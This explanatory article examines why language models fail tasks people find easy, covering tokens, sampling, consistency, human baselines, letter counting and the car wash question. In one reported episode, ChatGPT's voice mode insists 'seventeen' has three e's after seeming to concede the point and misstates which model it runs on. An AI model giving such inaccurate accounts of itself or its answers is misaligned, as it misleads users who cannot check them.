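# Language model failures on tasks people find easy, and how far people can rely on models in joint work

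## What makes a task easy, and how a language model receives it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, write software and do mathematics, and the models are far better at some of this than at other tasks that look simpler. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the decades-old Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. According to the conjecture, a map built out of polynomials has an inverse that also consists of polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions that meets this condition but has no such inverse.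 *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

Fable 5 is also bad at counting separate regions in an image, such as the areas of grassland in an aerial photograph. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 85 picture puzzles of 17 kinds, including five that ask for such a count. Fable 5 got none of these five right, while the three people who took the same test got all five. Over the whole set, the model solved 3.5% and the people averaged 96.1%. The model had no tools, so it could not write a program to analyse the pictures.

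### Where the word "jagged" comes from

This unevenness is usually called "jagged intelligence". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the term to a post of 25 July 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI. Karpathy's example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Within minutes, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, pointed out that he and his co-authors had written of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase.

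Jaggedness means that a model's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on a similar or easier one. People are also better at some things than others, but Karpathy, quoted by Metz (2026) in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, points out that a person's abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can almost certainly compare two decimals. Metz also notes that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in models in 2024 and early 2025 have since gone, so a reported failure means little without the model's name and the date.

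The observation that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines is much older. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In *The Universal Robot*, he recalled that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. The reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed altogether. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection has had so long to refine them, while abstract thought is recent and feels hard because people are not very good at it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagrees with the usual reading of this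 pattern, known as Moravec's paradox. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and doesn't think it predicts what will be hard for machines.

Some current results resemble Moravec's. In *HandsOn* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 succeeded in 29 of 660 trials. A limit on the number of calls to the model cut 260 trials short, so a higher limit might have helped, but all ten attempts to cover a box failed without reaching it. People cover a box by hand without thinking, but they might find it much harder to steer a simulated robot through the task with the same commands. The evolutionary explanation does not cover everything that people now call jagged. For example, comparing 9.11 with 9.9 takes no perception or movement, and pocket calculators have done it for half a century.

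### How a model produces an answer

A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text. A training program gives the model a passage with the next word missing, and the model returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", where "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the many billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Later stages of training turn this text predictor into a model that can hold a conversation and follow instructions.

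A language model receives text as tokens, chunks that are often whole words and often parts of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, of which roughly 30–40% are pieces of words. An algorithm chooses the tokens by frequency, so a rare word is usually split into several. The model receives each token as an identification number and converts it into a long list of numbers that reflects which other tokens tend to appear around it in text. The input does not include spelling, which is the usual explanation for why models miscount letters. Software also encodes each picture once, as a fixed sequence of tokens.

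To write an answer, the software picks one token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Normally it picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. If the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.7 and "eight" a probability of 0.3, about three in ten runs on the same question will produce "eight". Each chosen token becomes part of the input for everything after it, so one unlucky pick early on can make the rest of the answer wrong too.

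A language model draws on its weights, which ordinary use does not change, and on the text in its context window. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the question, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own output. A remark from last week has no effect unless something puts it back into the window.

A language model can solve more problems when it writes out intermediate steps. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that models of the standard design (transformers) cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Writing out the steps gets around this limit because each step becomes input for the next. Users used to prompt for the steps by adding "think step by step" to their question, and companies now train models to produce them. Karpathy,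 quoted in Willison (2025), explains that models are trained on problems whose answers a computer can check and are rewarded for right answers, and that they learn to break problems into intermediate calculations without being shown how. The working that a model writes for itself before it answers or acts is called reasoning text. Karpathy also considers this training one source of jaggedness, because ability rises sharply near subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

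A language model runs inside other software, called the harness, which decides what goes into the context window, what is kept from one step to the next, and which tools the model has, such as a web browser or a way to run code. When the text of a long job outgrows the window, the harness can delete the oldest part or replace it with a condensed version (compaction). Such choices can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with the official harness, and 38.3% after OpenAI switched on compaction and a setting that retains earlier reasoning text. The weights were the same both times, so a score measures the model and its harness together.

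### Accuracy and consistency

Because a model's answers are sampled, a single attempt is weak evidence of how well it does on a question. Accuracy is the share of attempts that are correct, and consistency is whether repeated attempts at the same task give the same result. Two models can have the same accuracy but very different consistency.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions five times. Model A answers six of the questions correctly every time and the other four incorrectly every time. Model B answers every question correctly on three of the five attempts. Both are correct on 30 of 50 attempts, an accuracy of 60%. Someone who works with A can learn which questions not to give it. B could get any question wrong on a single attempt, but taking its majority answer across the five attempts would get all ten right, while doing the same for A would not improve its accuracy.

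Real models are a mixture of A and B. In *2d-fet-bench* (2026), a test that runs from spatial reasoning to transistor design, GPT-5.6 Luna made five attempts at each of 128 tasks and was right in 399 of the 640 attempts (62.3%). It solved 103 tasks at least once and 56 (43.8%) all five times. If every attempt had had the same 62.3% chance of success, about 12 tasks would have had five successes (0.623 to the fifth power is about 0.094) and about one would have had none. The actual numbers were 56 and 25, so the tasks differed a lot in how hard they were for this model, as with A. But the model got 47 tasks, more than a third of the total, right on some attempts and wrong on others. A screenshot of one answer to any of those tasks would not show how reliably the model solves it.

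How consistent a model needs to be depends on whether someone can check its answers. A model searching for a counterexample can fail a thousand times and still succeed, because a proof checker will confirm the attempt that works. A person who asks for advice usually gets one answer and acts on it, so the model needs to be more consistent.

Repeating a question word for word is also a mild test. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish outright failure from performance that looks adequate but proves unstable under small changes. In an example from the Yale Review's essay, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were "a bit smaller than average". Every model they tested did substantially worse.

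### Three readings of a failed test

A model that repeatedly fails at a task may still have the knowledge the task requires. Psychologists who study infants and animals allow for this possibility mainly by distinguishing competence from performance, an idea that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, yet they stare longer, as if surprised, at an object that floats without support. They know that things fall but are too clumsy to show it when they handle toys. In other cases, the distinction helps confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees do not speak, which might be because of their vocal tracts,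 so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and Firestone accepts this as a sign that the competence is missing.

For language models, it helps to divide performance failures further by whether the obstacle is in the model or the test. A failed test can then mean that the model lacks the ability, that it has the ability but did not use it, or that the test kept it from using the ability.

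Firestone's example of a machine lacking an ability comes from image-recognition networks of the time. Kim and colleagues trained nine of them to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial. All nine stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape encloses another.

An ability that a model has but does not use is harder to demonstrate, because one has to find evidence of it elsewhere. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small network that had already formed a general method for modular addition (sums that wrap around, like the hours on a clock) but still answered new sums poorly for a while, because answers memorised in training interfered. Everyday questions can have a similar structure. They may contain a salient cue (a prominent detail that suggests an answer) and a hidden constraint (an unstated requirement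 that decides the right one). When chatbots advised a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, the cue was the short distance and the constraint was that his car had to get there too.

The way a model is tested can also make a task harder. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, compared two ways of finding out whether a model has learned that "every child has studied" is correct and "every child have studied" is not. One was to ask the model which sentence is better, and the other was to compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so the question itself was adding a difficulty unrelated to grammar.

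We can choose between these readings by changing the conditions and running the test again, as Zhang and colleagues did with their puzzles. More reasoning text barely helped. When they let coding agents built on such models write and run their own image-analysis programs, scores rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%, still far below the human average. So the ban on tools explains some of the gap, but a large part remains. One could object that a program that counts regions is no more evidence of sight than a calculator is of mental arithmetic. That objection is fair if the question is what the model itself can do, but it matters much less to someone who only wants the regions counted.

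Disputes of this kind are often about what the ability includes, and both sides can accept the same scores. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at letter analogies when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, a separate skill that models did badly at without tools.

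Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction: they readily suspect that a model's success doesn't reflect real ability, but accept its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability. The complaint seems right, but the opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because with some ingenuity one can blame any failure on the test. The claim that a model could have done a task is a guess until someone produces a run in which it does the task without a hint that gives the answer away.

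### Why "easy" needs a human baseline

People's results deserve the same suspicion. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Measuring human performance guards against this. A task is easy if measurements show that most untrained people do it correctly and quickly, and a human baseline is the score of people who did the same task under stated conditions. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes how to run the human half of the comparison.

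Whether people or language models do better on a task can depend on the test conditions. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf recount, people beat language models at sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better.

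*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect directly by showing people 960 picture questions under four viewing conditions. People got 66.9% right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then the question. They got 81.0% right when they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked. On one of the ten sets of questions, the conditions made a difference of 24 points. Of the 20 models that took the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse and 6 beat the people who could take their time. In most published comparisons, readers can't tell which of these groups the human score resembles. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues examined, 52 had no human baseline, and only one of the others stated a time limit.

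"The same conditions" cannot always be identical. Firestone gives the example of research on reward, where researchers would not pay rats in dollars just to treat them the same as people. Researchers must match whatever would otherwise explain a difference in performance, above all the items, the answer options, the scoring and the amount of preparation, and they should record the remaining differences. Kang and colleagues could not reproduce a published human score of 98.95% on a test of small details in large pictures. Their own participants scored 60.6% at best, quite possibly because they viewed the pictures at a fixed size and could not zoom in.

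The human baseline for the grass-counting puzzles comes from only three people. Each did the full set at their own pace, under the same scoring rules as the models, and they scored between 94.1% and 97.6%. Three people would be too few to establish a gap of five or ten points between people and model, but the gap here is more than 90 points, several times the largest effect of viewing conditions that Kang and colleagues found.

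## Counting the letters in a word

The question "How many r's are there in strawberry?" became famous because many language models answered "two". Models make this mistake partly because they receive tokens instead of letters, but that is not the only cause, since models that can spell a word correctly have also miscounted its letters.

### What the model receives

GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*). The model receives an identification number for each token, and these numbers don't contain information about the token's letters. To count the r's without writing anything down, the model must have learned in training that "str" has one r, "aw" has none and "berry" has two, and it must add these up.

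A model asked to count the letters in a word is like an English speaker asked how many e's there are in the French word for "strawberry". The question does not show the French spelling, but a person who remembers that the word is "fraise" can count the e's. Similarly, a model may have a token's spelling in its weights even though the input does not show it.

Learning the spellings takes a lot of training, partly because the same word can appear in many forms. When "strawberry" is in capitals, for example, the last part of the word is split into the tokens "B" and "ERRY". Rabe and colleagues list 16 ways of writing the word, with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, which use 22 distinct tokens in total.

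Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Strawberry Problem* that training text also rarely states which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. To find out how models learn spelling anyway, they trained small models on invented words made of random letters. The models did 19 text-editing tasks, 12 of which depended on letters, such as removing every r from a sentence. Accuracy on these 12 stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer.

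With 8,192 four-letter words, the smallest model (10 million weights) had not reached this point after 750,000 training steps. A model with 15 times as many weights reached it after 81,000 steps. The smallest model reached it after 77,000 steps once the researchers added a component that reads the letters inside each token. The step counts don't carry over to ChatGPT, because these models are tiny by commercial standards and random words are not English. But the experiment shows that a model can learn spelling from tokens alone, and that it learns much faster when it has access to the letters.

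Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, investigated where models get clues about the letters in a token. They trained a separate small network to predict from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model converts a token into. The network was right 84.0% of the time with embeddings from GPT-J, an older public model, and 66.7% with those from a small model that Sato and Sasano had trained themselves, compared with 50% for guessing. For the small model, accuracy was 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters but 62.3% on tokens of seven or more.

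Some of the clues come from meaning and grammar, since words with similar roles often share letters (many English adverbs end in "ly"). Others come from the tokenizer, whose rules for splitting words depend on the letters, so the order of the tokens also gives information about those letters. When Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the training text at random, the network was still right 58.2% of the time.

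Larger models have learned much more than this. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each consist of a single token. The models spelled 99.8% and 99.9% of them correctly. According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), models reconstruct the spelling in their middle and later layers, after several stages of processing.

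### How much tokens explain

Researchers disagree about how much of the counting problem comes from tokens. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) calls tokenization a key factor. *StringLLM* (2024) goes further and argues that tokens do not contain enough information about characters for a model to analyse strings properly.

In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, for the number of r's in 7,790 English words. It got 1,188 wrong (15.25%). They then fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case a different 7,790 words with the number of r's in each. The fine-tuned model got only 57 of the original words wrong (about 0.7%).

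The tokenizer was the same before and after the extra training, so tokens did not make it impossible for GPT-4o to count letters, though they may well be why it needed that training. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. But that cannot be all it learned, because its error rate on the letter m also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%, although none of the training examples asked about m. The model may already have had information about spelling and learned to use it better. It may also have become better at guessing, since most words contain no m or just one. The error rate for the letter a hardly changed (12.98% before, 12.62% after), and Conde and colleagues do not explain why.

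The study did not test people on the same words, so there is no human baseline for the 15.25%. Rabe and colleagues cite a separate comparison by Shin and Kaneko, which found that people did better than models on spelling tasks. But people also make mistakes. For example, Conde and colleagues list the pieces of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", with one, one and two r's, which adds up to four, although the word has three.

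If errors came mainly from how a word is split into tokens, some splits should be much harder than others. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, tested this by asking seven models, including GPT-4o, questions about 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first. On average, they counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 89.5% of the time.

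Uzan and Pinter calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with properties of the word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which accuracy falls as the property increases. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.01 with the number of tokens, −0.10 with the length of the word and −0.34 with the number of times the letter occurs. So the four s's in "mississippi" mattered more than the number of tokens it was split into. Six of the seven models showed this pattern. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, for which the length of the word mattered most.

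Tokens mattered more when models had to locate a letter. The models found the last occurrence of a letter, such as the final n in "cinnamon", only 32.4% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on such questions fell as the token containing the letter got longer, and no other property that Uzan and Pinter measured correlated more strongly with its answers.

This is good evidence that the particular way "strawberry" is split into tokens does not cause the wrong count. It is weaker evidence about the effect of tokens in general. All seven models use tokens, so comparing them cannot show how a model would do if it received individual letters.

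Rabe and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained two models of about 800 million weights on the same text in the same order, but added each token's spelling to its embedding in one of them. The ordinary model got 12.6% right on letter counting, and the one with the spellings got 27.4%. Neither model could write a single word backwards, and both usually wrote it forwards instead. Low scores are not surprising for small models without any training in reasoning, but the results suggest that counting is itself difficult for them, even with access to the letters.

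### Common answers and rare ones

McCoy and colleagues have an explanation that also covers tasks that have little to do with tokens. They argue that a system's mistakes should reflect the problem it developed to solve, which for a language model is predicting the next word of internet text. A model should therefore be more accurate when the task is common in such text and when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. A probable input should also help, but to a lesser extent. They expected this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant.

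The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding works the same way for every shift, but some shifts are much more common online. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in forums, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example.

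In 2023, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got at least half right with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would be unlikely to fail at 2. Although a shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents.

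The answer mattered as well as the task. With the shift fixed at 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 13% when it was a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well the answer fits the input, and the second is how probable the answer is as text. In a cipher only one answer fits, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model estimates the fit imperfectly and gives wrong answers a little credit. Suppose a model gives the correct but odd sentence a fit of 0.6 and a fluent wrong one a fit of 0.1. If the fluent sentence is 100 times as probable as text, its relative score is 10, compared with 0.6 for the correct one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour resembles this calculation, not that models carry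 it out. GPT-4's mistakes often look like this. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The same account may apply to counting. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 is the more common number in text. Uzan and Pinter found that models tend to undercount, and do worse when a letter occurs more often. The account would also fit this finding if people write more about words that contain a letter once or twice than about words that contain it four times. A simpler explanation is that each extra occurrence is one more that the model can miss. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

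Training for reasoning reduced these effects but did not remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But on the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

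DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed a similar bias towards normal English in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025). It decoded a message correctly, but its reasoning text repeatedly included the objection that the result "does not make sense in English". Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models can handle ciphers.

### What fixed the strawberry question

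The simplest remedy is to have the model spell the word out before it counts. Each letter then becomes its own token in the context window, so the model no longer has to recall how many r's are in "berry". But the model can still miscount. In an example from *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a model correctly wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then answered that there were two r's.

Longer reasoning text helps much more reliably, because the model can go through the letters one by one and check the result. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three models count letters with reasoning text. They also made the models answer immediately, 64 times per question, and took the most common reply. With Chinese-language prompts, DeepSeek-R1 was right 99.2% of the time with reasoning text and 55.8% without it. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a much smaller model, was right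 73.3% of the time with it and 17.3% without.

The immediate answer still influenced the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's first guess for "strawberry" was two, and after working out that the answer was three, it kept rechecking for a long time. Across the counting questions, its reasoning text was 32% longer for the half where its first guesses were furthest from its final answers than for the other half. To test whether the question kept making the model return to its first guess, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the smaller model's context window as soon as that model reached an answer. The text after that point was about a third shorter, and accuracy hardly changed.

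A model with tools can also write a program, and counting a letter takes one line of code, but the program has to be right. In *StringLLM*'s tests, three small models from 2024 wrote programs to process random strings and got between 14% and 22% of the tasks right. Fine-tuning raised this to between 67% and 74%.

Developers may also have trained their models on the strawberry question itself. Rabe and colleagues published screenshots from January 2026 that they regard as evidence of this. If they are right, a correct answer to that question is no evidence that a model can count letters, because the model may have learned the answer in training.

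Slightly changed versions of the question are a better test than the original. By November 2025, the leading models answered the original correctly, but Rabe and colleagues still found variants that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini got wrong. Gemini failed when they added an extra r to "strawberry" and a parenthesis meant to confuse it. Made-up words and other misspellings also caused mistakes. A misspelled word is hard under every explanation given so far: the tokenizer splits it differently, the text is improbable, and a memorised "three" is wrong. Rabe and colleagues chose these examples from a handful of attempts, so the examples show that such failures were easy to find at the time, but not how often they happened.

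Few people need a language model to count the letters in a word. But Hou, Hu and Zhang argue in *SubTokenTest* that the underlying weakness matters for practical work that requires a model to keep track of individual characters, such as reading tables or finding a route on a map drawn in text.

### Three e's in "seventeen"

On 13 September 2026, a content creator who goes by Husk posted a recording of a conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode, which Landymore (2026) describes in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*. Husk asked how many e's are in "seventeen", and the system answered three. It then spelled the word aloud correctly, with all four e's, and again gave the total as three. Husk corrected it several times. At one point it replied "Alright", but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it answered, "No, it's still three." It had also told Husk that its underlying model was GPT-6.

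That was wrong too, according to an OpenAI employee who replied to the post. Voice mode was using GPT-Live-1, an older model that can delegate a question to a more powerful one but had not done so here. *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release* (Deutscher, 2026) dates the model's launch to 8 July, only about two months earlier. Three days before Husk's post, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* had presented delegating "deeper reasoning" as one of the model's features. Husk asked why a user's objections would not prompt the system to delegate, and the employee called this a "good point".

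The mistake resembles the earlier one with S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y. The system had just produced the correct spelling, so hidden letters cannot fully explain the wrong count. The five wrong answers in one conversation are weaker evidence than five independent attempts would be, because each "three" became part of the conversation and may have made the next one more probable.

The episode does show that users may not know which model is answering them. ChatGPT uses several models, and its software decides which one handles a question. Husk asked the system which model it was, and it named the wrong one. People who had seen GPT-6 do difficult mathematics could easily have expected the same ability from voice mode, and people who saw the clip could easily have concluded that GPT-6 can't count to four. Husk could check the answer by looking at the word, but someone who asks voice mode about a medicine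 or a tax rule usually can't check the answer, and would have no reason to suspect that a stronger model was available but had not been used.

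## Advising someone to walk to the car wash

Tokens partly explain why models miscount letters, but they can't explain a mistake that became famous in February 2026. A Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

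### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Opper, a company that sells access to many language models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich (2026) reports the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* and recommends Opper's product as a remedy, so the company has a commercial interest in the results. However, the test was simple, and Opper published the data.

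On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 models correctly answered that the person should drive. Opper then asked each model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten, while the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right all ten times.

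The wrong answers gave similar reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some right answers rested on equally poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than the drive. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the man should walk.

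Many people objected that humans would fail this question too. Opper had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive, far fewer than people joking about the question had assumed. Seven of the 53 models did better over ten attempts, and GPT-5 did about as well, with seven correct answers out of ten.

### Careless answers or an unclear question

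The 28.5% of participants who chose to walk may have answered carelessly, since they had two buttons and little reason to think hard, or they may have understood the question differently. Random clicking alone is unlikely to explain the result. Half of random clicks would be right, so 57% of participants would have had to click at random to produce 28.5% wrong answers. Many of those who chose to walk probably read the question and either were misled by the short distance, as the models were, or had some other situation in mind.

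Some people on social media called the question unclear, and IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* gives their view some support. In it, IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says nobody should be surprised when a model misjudges an intentionally murky question. A chatbot could ask what the user means, but her colleague Chris Hay thinks this "would get annoying really quickly".

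*The Car Wash Test*, an essay on Substack, defends the question with an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. When a speaker mentions nothing unusual, listeners may assume the ordinary case. Here, they may assume that the man is with his car, the car runs, and he wants it washed at the car wash he mentions.

The models' reasons are also evidence against the claim that the question is ambiguous. Someone who read the question differently might say that the man should walk over to pay and fetch the car afterwards. In a later poll by Opper, *I want to wash my car*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave roughly this reason. But most of the models that chose walking wrote about fuel, engine wear and exercise, and never mentioned where the car was. Opper did not publish reasons from the 10,000 people, so we can't check their answers in the same way.

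A stricter test with human raters was inconclusive. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote everyday questions with hidden constraints and kept only those on which at least four of five raters agreed, and which raters answered confidently and found reasonably natural in wording. A version of the car wash question failed, both originally and after a rewrite. The rules also applied to variants of each question, including one without the constraint, and Li and colleagues do not report which requirement the car wash question failed.

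Raters chose the action that the constraint requires 96.5% of the time on the 100 questions that passed. That figure is high partly because the same ratings were used to select the questions. A careful person's chance of getting the car wash question right is probably between 71.5% and 96.5%.

### The frame problem

Jo connects the car wash with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They were writing about programs that reason with explicit logical rules. Such a program needs rules for what each action changes, such as the walker's location when someone walks. It also needs rules for what the action leaves unchanged, such as the car's location, its color and the price of a wash. Nobody can write all of these rules, because the list of unchanged things has no end. Philosophers later used the same name for the broader question of how anyone finds the few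 relevant facts without going through everything they know.

The reasoning is trivial once someone has picked out the relevant facts. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) writes them as formal rules and works backwards from the goal. Only a car wash can wash the car, and it can only wash a car that is in the same place. The car is still with its owner, so any successful plan has to move it to the car wash. A program with these rules can't recommend walking, but a person had to know which rules to include.

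A language model has no such list of rules, and its training text certainly included the relevant facts. Jo tested whether stating the missing fact in the prompt helps. With no instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 attempts. When Jo gave it a general role as an adviser and a profile of the user, Sarah, whose Honda Civic was parked in her driveway, it answered correctly in 6 of 20 attempts. Including the car's location helped a little, but most of the time the model still based its answer on the distance.

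### How much the car matters to the answer

Li and colleagues measured this pull between the distance and the car directly. They used seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), which let them read off the probabilities of the two answers without sampling any text. Their score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At a score of 2.2, for example, "walk" is about nine times as probable. Li and colleagues calculated the score for car washes at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. They did the same for a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

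None of the seven models had a flat curve for the car wash. The preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for the coffee shop, but the whole curve was lower. Qwen3-32B, for example, had a score of 8.4 for coffee 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. Its score first turned negative, favouring driving, at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it would still advise someone to walk to a car wash a kilometre away. If a model treated the presence of the car as a requirement, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance, and the curve could be flat.

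The constraint therefore shifts the decision but does not determine it. The average shift towards driving ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 points across the seven models. Li and colleagues also report that the two curves correlate strongly (0.80 to 0.97), as any two curves that fall with distance would. The stronger evidence is that six of the seven models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The results were similar for filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre. Across all three situations, these six models preferred the right answer for only 9 of 108 prompts.

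The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its curve also fell as the distance grew. It was right because it favoured walking only weakly even for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, so a modest shift was enough to make the car wash score negative. A test with only the original question would have made this model appear to understand the constraint.

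These scores measure the answer a model gives before writing any reasoning, which may differ from the answer a user sees. In Opper's test, where models also had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in only one of ten attempts.

### Five kinds of hidden constraint

To find out how common such mistakes are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts and gave each one ten times to 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, a salient cue suggested one answer and a hidden constraint required the other. The constraints were of five kinds:

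- *Presence*: something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- *Capability*: the chosen means cannot do the job, such as carrying a sofa home on foot.
- *Validity*: a precondition does not hold, as when someone wants to drive on a flat tyre.
- *Scope*: the business does not offer the service, such as tyre repair at an ordinary petrol station.
- *Procedure*: a step is missing or the time is wrong, for example because the shop is closed.

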